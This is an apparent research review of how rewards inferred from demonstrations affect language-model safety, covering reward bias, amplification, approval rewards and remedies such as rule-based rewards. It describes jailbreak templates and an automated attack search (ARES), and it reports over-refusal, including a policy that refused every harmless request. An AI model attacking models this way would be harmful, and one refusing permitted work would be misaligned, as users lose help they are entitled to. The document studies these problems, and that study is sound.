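In the AIHF experiments, the policy stayed closer to its starting model than the standard pipeline's policy did. Li and colleagues attribute this to fitting the reward and the policy to the same demonstrations used to train the starting model. If the starting model is safe, staying close to it helps keep the policy safe. This explanation would not apply if a developer took a safe chat model and trained it on a reward inferred from an unrelated helpfulness corpus.

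### Training on harmless prompts

A reward changes the balance between safe and harmful answers only if their scores differ. Cho and colleagues put this as a bound. Let s be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let w = exp(r / β), the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling. For a given prompt, the share of safe answers changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

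where the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's answers. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Their main application is reinforcement learning on maths or code, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. Such a program gives every answer to a dangerous request the same score, zero, so the covariance is also zero. The covariance is not guaranteed to be zero for a reward inferred from demonstrations, which is usually a neural network that gives different scores to different answers on any prompt. If it gives higher scores to detailed answers that comply with the request, the covariance on dangerous prompts is negative.

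Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training. Reinforcement learning on maths or code lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, and supervised fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations raised it by 24.8. They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning maintains safety.

The average hides losses in some models. On the 1,000 BeaverTails requests, the rate rose for four models, by between 0.6 and 5.8 points, and fell only for two built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had started at 62.6%. The largest rise, from 9.9% to 15.7%, was in the model that had been safest at the start, and it is too large for sampling error alone to explain. A tie in the reward therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing unsafe requests, because updates made on maths prompts also change parameters that the model uses elsewhere.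 The loss was still much smaller than in the two models fine-tuned from the same starting point on demonstrations, although their training data also differed.

Harmless training prompts differ in their effect on safety. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that has a model answer each prompt many times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. They used five chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training on maths competition problems alone left the rate of harmful answers roughly unchanged in most tests. Adding 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback raised the rate in all three models they tried.

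Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to comply in general. If so, maths experiments understate the risk of inferring a reward from a conversational corpus such as UltraChat, whose prompts resemble the UltraFeedback instructions much more closely than maths problems do. However, the reward in this experiment came from majority votes, not from demonstrations.

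### Weak penalties and long optimisation

Repeated optimisation can make a rare failure common. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and the reward always scores compliance above refusal. If a developer generates four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer complies about 4% of the time. If the developer then trains the model to reproduce the kept answers and repeats the process, the rate rises to 15% in the second round, 47% in the third and 92% in the fourth. A KL penalty slows this growth. Compliance stays at 1% if the reward scores both answers equally, and falls if the reward favours refusal.

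Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta to try to increase the number of "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand receives one. They trained the chatbot by repeatedly selecting from four answers, with a KL penalty. They built the reward model from a million conversations, each ending in an answer labeled by whether it had received a heart. Like WildReward, the reward model learned from single answers instead of comparisons, but most of its examples counted as negative, so they were not demonstrations.

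This reward sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. The researchers tried to filter out these examples with a lightweight safety classifier, but this barely helped. They kept the biased reward and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

Three models were trained from the same instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, and only the weight on the approval reward differed. Each reward had its own prompts. The safety prompts were adversarial, and the approval prompts came from real users.

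| Weight on approval reward | Safety violations | False refusals | Helpfulness score | Love reactions compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 1.53 | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 1.46 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 1.28 | +28% |

Adding the approval reward raised the rate of safety violations by about 1.4 percentage points, and tripling its weight did not raise it further. The paper gives no margin of error for these rates, so part of the change may be noise. A reward with a known bias against refusals therefore did little damage to safety in this system.

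The policy responded to the approval reward in other ways, so weak optimisation does not explain the small effect. Users often attach hearts to farewells, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the highest weight. That version also sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The KL penalty did not prevent these changes, so it is unlikely to have protected refusals by itself.

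The safety reward is a more likely explanation, since it acted on dangerous prompts, while the approval reward acted on ordinary ones. But Han and colleagues did not train a version without the safety reward, so their results don't distinguish its effect from that of the starting model. They tested a biased reward only alongside a safety reward. A developer who used an inferred reward alone would have only the reference model and the KL penalty to keep the model safe.

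### Rewarding a model for its own habits

The endogenous reward is a special case because the same model can supply both the reward and the reference. Li and colleagues, who proposed it, warned that training on it could amplify the model's biases, and their formulas show how. The endogenous reward for an answer is α · log π₀(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the best policy under a KL penalty is

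π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

With α = β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. If the model has one way of refusing a dangerous request and one way of complying, a 60% chance of refusing becomes 69%, and a 40% chance of refusing becomes 31%. Li and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their maths experiment. With that β and α = 1, the exponent would be 101 instead of 2, and the exact solution would put almost all the probability on the most likely answer. Real training stops well short of the exact solution but moves in that direction.

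A model that usually complies could still drift towards refusing, because the formula favours individual answers that are already likely, even when most answers are of another kind. Suppose a model complies 60% of the time, using 1,000 equally likely wordings, and refuses 40% of the time, using four equally likely wordings. Each refusal has a probability of 10%, and each compliant answer only 0.06%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the refusal rate from 40% to about 99%. A penalty on refusing could spread through stock phrases, but here the same phrases would make refusals more likely, including on harmless prompts that the model sometimes refuses.

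Khattar and colleagues' majority-vote reward gives some indirect evidence, since it too favours what the model already tends to write. When they added harmful prompts to the maths training, models that mostly refused those prompts generally refused more often. On one set of prompts, one model's rate of harmful answers rose from 82% to 94%, as simple amplification would predict, but another's fell from 74% to zero. The method counts votes by an answer's last words, and the researchers note that refusals tend to end in the same few words while harmful answers vary, so refusals can win the vote even when they are in the minority.

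Li and colleagues trained and tested only on maths, so their warning about amplified biases is a prediction from the theory. The endogenous reward also differs from a majority vote, so whether it would push the model towards refusing or complying with a given dangerous request would depend on both how often the starting model refuses and how similar its refusals are.

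## How can safety preferences be kept or restored?

The remedy for a missing safety preference depends on why it is missing. If the corpus has no dangerous requests, developers need to add some, with good answers. If its refusals cancel out, they need to add harmful answers for comparison. When one score has to express both helpfulness and safety, they can give safety a separate reward or limit. When they can state the preference in words, they can have a language model check for it directly instead of inferring it.

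### Adding safety demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning can learn a safety preference if the demonstrations contain one. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar took the prompts, but not the human comparisons, from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and had GPT-4 write a demonstration for each. They treated harmlessness and helpfulness as separate tasks, starting from GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness.

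GPT-4's content filter interfered with the harmlessness data. Only 25,600 of the 42,500 training prompts received a demonstration, a loss of about 40%, compared with under 3% for the helpfulness prompts. If the filter mostly blocked the worst requests, the corpus lost the examples that matter most for learning a safety reward. López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar loss in a refusal pipeline they audited, which dropped a fifth of its harmful prompts.

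The usual way to infer the reward is to train a classifier D to estimate the probability that an answer is a demonstration, and to use log D − log(1 − D) as the score. But when GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a small model writes the contrast samples, the classifier can tell them apart by GPT-4's verbs and formatting. Sun and van der Schaar therefore fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations first, then trained the reward model to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because these two models are closely related, differences between their answers are more likely to reflect what the fine-tuned model learned from the demonstrations.

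A perfect classifier of this kind would give D = π_SFT / (π_SFT + π₀), where π₀ is the original model. Substituting this into the score gives

r(x, y) = log π_SFT(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

This is the log-ratio reward from *Beyond Imitation* with an earlier reference model, so it also removes any preference that the two models share. Here, however, a separate network learns the score from examples, which may help it generalise to answers with similar meanings.

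To test the rewards, the researchers generated several answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and asked GPT-4 to compare it with an alternative. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the demonstration-based reward won, tied and lost.

| Alternative | Harmlessness (won / tied / lost) | Helpfulness (won / tied / lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without selection | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
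| Selection by a reward trained on human comparisons | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |

The demonstration-based reward did better than the comparison-based one on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. GPT-4 may have favoured answers that resembled its own demonstrations, but that bias should have helped on both tasks. So inferring a reward from demonstrations does not by itself prevent the reward from reflecting safety preferences.

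The result may not carry over to a modern chat model. GPT-2 had no safety training, so fine-tuning it on GPT-4's answers greatly changed its behaviour on harmful prompts, and the reward was inferred from that change. A chat model that already refused these prompts would change little, so the inferred reward would barely favour refusals. The experiment also used a separate model and reward for each task, so no single reward had to favour refusals on dangerous prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones.

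Covering dangerous requests in general may still leave out some kinds of harm. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with 1,000 harmful prompts in each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. For each prompt, a language model wrote a few reasoning steps of at most five words each, followed by a refusal. The researchers used RFT's objective to infer a separate reward for each category, then trained two chat models on those rewards with reinforcement learning.

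The full method, DR-IRL, also weights the prompts during policy training. One factor in the weight is σ(δ) / σ(δ̄), where δ measures how much the model's current reply differs from the demonstrated refusal and δ̄ is the average for the category. With an average of 0.5, the factor runs from 0.80 for a reply identical to the refusal to about 1.17 for one that has nothing in common with it. The other factor depends on the gap in reward between the demonstrations and the model's replies. The weights do not change the learned rewards.

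The table compares the original models with versions trained in three ways. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. The next two columns give refusal rates on harmful prompts. GSM8K tests school maths.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | XSTest | WildChat | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.41 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama, conventional reward | 0.81 | 91.5% | 55.6% | 82.4% |
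| Llama, inferred rewards | 0.89 | 96.5% | 67.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama, inferred rewards with weighting | 0.94 | 99.0% | 74.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, original | 0.38 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen, conventional reward | 0.52 | 89.5% | 56.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen, inferred rewards | 0.60 | 95.0% | 72.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen, inferred rewards with weighting | 0.88 | 98.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% |

The inferred rewards did better than the conventional reward throughout, but the training data also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of IRL. The weighting added 0.04 to Llama's StrongREJECT score and 0.28 to Qwen's. Qwen's gain is surprisingly large for such mild weights.

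The main worry is over-refusal, because every demonstration in the set is a refusal, the opposite imbalance from a helpfulness corpus. If the reward in the earlier three-feature illustration were inferred from harmful prompts alone, it would score refusing a harmless request about 1.08 points above answering it helpfully. Cheng and colleagues used XSTest only to measure refusals of harmful prompts, so their results don't show whether over-refusal occurred. The maths scores held up, but they are weak evidence on this point because maths problems look nothing like dangerous requests.

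Some of the demonstrations are needless or badly reasoned refusals. In one, the model declines to respond to the claim that rural children are less clever than city children, citing a "language barrier". In another, it refuses to discuss the view that men also often face unfair treatment. When a reward is inferred from such examples, they are evidence that avoiding a subject altogether should be rewarded.

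Cheng and colleagues also tested the rewards directly. Given a curated refusal and a model's reply to the same prompt, the inferred rewards scored the refusal higher 91.1% of the time. A reward model from OpenAI did so 79% to 83% of the time, depending on the category. This test favours the inferred rewards because they had been trained to score refusals in the same drafting format higher.

Training seven rewards took about 120 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for a single reward covering all the categories. The single reward reached 0.92 on StrongREJECT, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the safety demonstrations rather than from dividing them up.

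### Supplying the harmful answer

Adding more refusals to the demonstrations won't help if the model that generates the contrast samples already refuses in the same way. A preference pair avoids this problem because it includes a harmful answer, whether or not the current model would generate one. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report for an open language model, describes a way to produce such pairs without asking people to compare answers.

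The developers label each answer as chosen or rejected according to how they produced it. For a harmful prompt, they generate the chosen answer with instructions that encourage a suitable refusal, such as pointing to a helpline when the prompt concerns self-harm. They get the rejected answer by applying a jailbreak template, or by prompting a model normally and keeping an output that a safety classifier flags. For a safe prompt, the chosen answer is an ordinary reply that passes the classifier, and the rejected answer is an over-refusal from a model instructed to refuse.

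These pairs cover both rows of the original test, the request about killing a person and the one about killing a Python process.

If jailbreak templates produce most of the harmful answers in the pairs and refusal templates produce all the needless refusals, the reward can learn to detect the templates. The developers generated candidates with five models and drew one pair per prompt at random, which should make any single model's style less predictive of the label. Errors in the safety classifier also carry over into the labels. The recipe does not require safe prompts that look dangerous, although López-Ávila and colleagues found that such prompts did more to reduce over-refusal.

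NVIDIA mixed the safety pairs with general preference data to train a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. Its average accuracy across subjects on RM-Bench improved over training, but that average doesn't isolate safety. The main results for the finished chat model cover knowledge, reasoning, tool use, conversation, long documents and translation, but not refusals. The recipe is a good match for the problem, but there is little published evidence of how much it helps.

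When inferring a reward, developers could add generated pairs as the comparison data in a joint method such as AIHF. Or they could keep the demonstration-based objective and, on dangerous prompts, replace the model's own contrast sample with an elicited harmful answer, so that training always compares a demonstrated refusal with a harmful answer.

If the second option is applied to the three-feature illustration so that every contrast sample on a dangerous prompt complies, the share of dangerous prompts needed for a refusal to outscore compliance falls from about 19% to about 14%. The reward also starts to favour over-refusal at a lower share, about 22% instead of 28%, so the pairs for safe prompts matter too.

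### Giving safety its own reward or limit

A single score lets a large gain in helpfulness pay for a loss of safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made the alternative well known. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and training produces a reward model r for the first and a cost model c for the second. The policy then has to solve

maximise the average of r(x, y), subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ d

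where d is the highest acceptable average cost. In practice, training maximises r − λc and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. While the average cost is above d, λ rises and harmful answers become more expensive. Once the cost falls below d, λ comes down again and helpfulness counts for more.

The two Beaver models in the RewardBench results came from this project. A reward inferred from demonstrations could replace the Beaver reward model and score helpfulness, while a separate model supplies the cost.

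A limit on the average harm score can hide failures on rare prompts. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1, any other answer scores 0, and the limit is 0.01. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a policy that complies with every dangerous request still satisfies the limit. Developers have to measure the average score on dangerous prompts separately, or account for the mix of prompts when setting the limit.

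The estimated cost may also be lower than the true cost because of chance in the test sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. They train the policy against a stricter version of the limit, then check on held-out data whether an upper confidence bound on the cost is within the actual limit. The procedure returns a model only if it passes, and the chance that a model exceeding the limit passes stays below a level chosen beforehand.

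For example, if a test of 300 answers to dangerous prompts finds no harmful ones, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 1%. The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test, and only to harm as the cost model measures it. If the cost model misses some kinds of harm, the policy can pass the test and still be unsafe.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety when it trained its R1 reasoning model in 2025. It trained the helpfulness reward on preference pairs and the safety reward on about 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, each general prompt came from either a helpfulness set or a safety set, which determined the reward used. The safety reward covered the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

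With this arrangement, the helpfulness reward can be wrong about refusals without directly affecting training on the prompts in the safety set, though updates on helpfulness prompts can still change the policy's behaviour elsewhere. The labels are also simpler than comparisons, since an annotator judges one answer at a time. But a needless refusal counts as safe, so safe-or-unsafe labels don't discourage over-refusal. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions had a similar division.

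### Writing the preference down

Inferring a preference makes most sense when nobody can specify it. Many safety preferences are easier to state, such as refusing a certain kind of request, apologising briefly and not lecturing. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned such statements into a reward. They started from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data, so their baseline is close to a reward inferred from helpfulness demonstrations.

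They first checked how this helpful-only reward scored four answers to prompts that called for a refusal: an ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and an answer with the forbidden content. The scores overlapped so much that they did not distinguish good refusals from forbidden content. This looks like a missing safety preference, a milder failure than the far-below-chance scores that Bai and colleagues and Tanwar and Atanasova found in their helpfulness-only rewards.

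The repair breaks the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, refuses, complies or judges the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

with about 20 features for each type of response. The weights w come from generated examples. For each of 6,700 prompts, a model writes four answers of known quality, and written rules determine their order. Fitting then minimises the average of

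max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

This penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. For example, if the helpful-only reward scores a recipe for poison two points above a refusal, the rules have to contribute at least three points in the refusal's favour.

Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response are enough. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 human-labelled answers. Much of the remaining expense comes from running the grader during reinforcement learning, because a small one isn't accurate enough. Accuracy on the statements was 94% for the largest grader, 75% for the next size down and 44% for the smallest.

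The best grader was a model fine-tuned only on helpfulness demonstrations. A model can therefore recognise refusals and forbidden content well when asked, even though a reward trained on similar data does not use this distinction. This supports the earlier suggestion that pretraining may supply the relevant knowledge without that knowledge affecting the reward score. The grader had detailed instructions and worked examples, so the result doesn't show that it would apply the right standard without them.

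Mu and colleagues compared three policies similar in size to GPT-4. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added human safety data, in which experienced annotators rated four answers to each of the same safety prompts. The safety data made up about 3% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the reward data. The third policy used the rules. The WildChat column covers 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Researchers on the team did the human evaluation without knowing which model wrote which answer.

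| Training | No forbidden content, WildChat | No forbidden content, human evaluation | Harmless requests answered, human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 69.3% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 99.8% | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed most of the forbidden content with almost no increase in over-refusal. The helpful-only policy produced forbidden content about 31% of the time on the flagged WildChat prompts. It looks fairly safe in the human evaluation partly because 283 of the 353 prompts in that evaluation were harmless.

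Mu and colleagues combine the two human-evaluation scores into one number, which is 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness data alone and 91.7 for human safety data. This number gives equal weight to forbidden answers and needless refusals. A developer who worried more about forbidden answers might prefer the human safety data, because the rate of forbidden answers on WildChat was 0.2% with that data and 4% with the rules.

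Training on the human data could probably have resulted in less over-refusal. A small amount of safety data was more than enough to change the policy, but after the first training run, the policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the reward data, which contained too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, and added a correction before the final comparison.

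Mu and colleagues also found that, in medium-sized models, reinforcement learning on the helpful-only reward made the policy safer than fine-tuning alone had, although neither the prompts nor the reward data included unsafe requests. They suggest that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, and that politeness goes with safety. So a penalty on refusing does not always spread to dangerous prompts, at least when the reward is learned from people's comparisons of answers.

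The rules can also correct a reward that makes a model refuse too often. Adding them to the reward trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal by 16%. The rules did not noticeably harm general ability, as scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed close to those of the other two policies.

The method depends on a good policy to write down and a way to tell which prompts it applies to. It is best suited to clear cases such as a short refusal. When the right answer gives partial help, as in safe completions, the statements would have to describe useful and safe help for each kind of problem. The grader's mistakes become part of the reward, and some of the published measurements use the same statements as training. The WildChat results don't depend on this overlap, since two other safety classifiers also found far less forbidden content with the rules than without them.

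Rules can label training pairs instead of acting as a reward. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large pool of rules and, for each pair of answers, selects those on which the two answers differ most. The selected rules determine which answer is labelled as better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. Choosing rules for each pair avoids scoring every answer on dozens of irrelevant ones, but the largest difference between two answers may not be the most important. RewardBench's safety average also gives extra credit for refusing, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of how well the model judges answers to harmless requests.

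### Searching for the failures that remain

All these remedies require developers to anticipate which prompts the reward will get wrong. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for those prompts automatically and then trains on them. A language model with its safety training removed assembles each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for help making a fake video, supposedly to educate a jury. The same model writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each attack.

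The system then tests the reward and the policy separately. If the reward scores the harmful answer too highly, it has failed even when the policy would have refused, because the policy could learn to exploit the error in later training. When an attack succeeds, the system becomes more likely to try similar ones in the next round. The researchers first retrain the reward on the pairs it got wrong, mixed with general preference data and examples that discourage over-refusal. They train the policy only after this repair, since the unrepaired reward would keep reinforcing the same harmful answers.

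Liang and colleagues report that the repaired reward model was more robust on RewardBench and kept its general ability. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the policy's share of safe answers (the policy was built from Qwen3-1.7B) rose from 75% to 95%. This gain was larger than the one from 10,800 general-purpose safety pairs, though ARES used only 4,000 examples. The whole process took about 13 hours on eight GPUs.

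Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%. Without the harmless examples meant to prevent it, the rate was 19%, so here too those examples prevented much of the increase. When the researchers repeated the search on the repaired system, the share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second search used the same building blocks as the first, so it could not reveal weaknesses outside them, such as harms that emerge over a long conversation.

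This kind of search would suit inferred rewards well. Before training any policy, a developer could run it on a reward learned from pasta recipes and homework help to check whether that reward ranks refusals below harmful answers. Developers could test the hypothesis on their own rewards this way in a few hours.

### Which remedies still avoid preference labels?

Most of the remedies need no human comparisons for the safety part, although some need other kinds of human judgement.

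| Remedy | Human judgement needed for the safety part | Tested on a reward inferred from demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety demonstrations (Sun and van der Schaar; Cheng and colleagues) | None beyond choosing prompts and checking some answers | Yes |
| Generated pairs (NVIDIA) | None; the method of generation sets the label | No |
| Separate cost with a limit (*Safe RLHF*) | Comparisons of harmlessness | No |
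| Separate safety reward (DeepSeek-R1) | Safe-or-unsafe labels for single answers | No |
| Rule-based rewards (Mu and colleagues) | A written policy and 518 labelled answers | No |
| Search and repair (Liang and colleagues) | None for the attacks, but general preference data for the rest | No |

The label-free options still rely partly on judgements made elsewhere. GPT-4, whose training included human comparisons, wrote the refusals in *InverseRLignment*. Safety classifiers and graders also depend on someone's earlier decisions about what counts as harm. A hospital could still benefit, because it could add public safety data to its own demonstrations without showing private records to annotators. It would then have to make sure that the learned reward did more than distinguish between the two data sources.

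Safety demonstrations are the only remedy that has been tested on inferred rewards, and neither experiment combined them with ordinary helpfulness demonstrations in a single reward. The experiments show that IRL can learn to favour refusals when dangerous prompts dominate the data, but not how many such prompts a large helpfulness corpus would need. The studies of data share answer that question mainly for policies rather than inferred rewards.

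The problem would be easier to find if developers could inspect the inferred reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) propose PARED, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations using a small set of features of each answer. A lightweight classifier learns which features separate the demonstrations from the policy's own samples. The resulting reward improved models both when it was used to choose among candidate answers and when it was used for reinforcement learning.

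With so few features, a developer could see whether the reward penalises refusing and whether any feature distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. If none does, the developer would have to add one before safety demonstrations could help. The yes-or-no statements from rule-based rewards would be natural candidates.

Rule-based rewards are also the easiest of the untested remedies to try, because the method adds rules to an existing score and fits their weights while keeping that score fixed. Researchers could replace Mu and colleagues' helpful-only reward with one inferred from helpfulness demonstrations and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.
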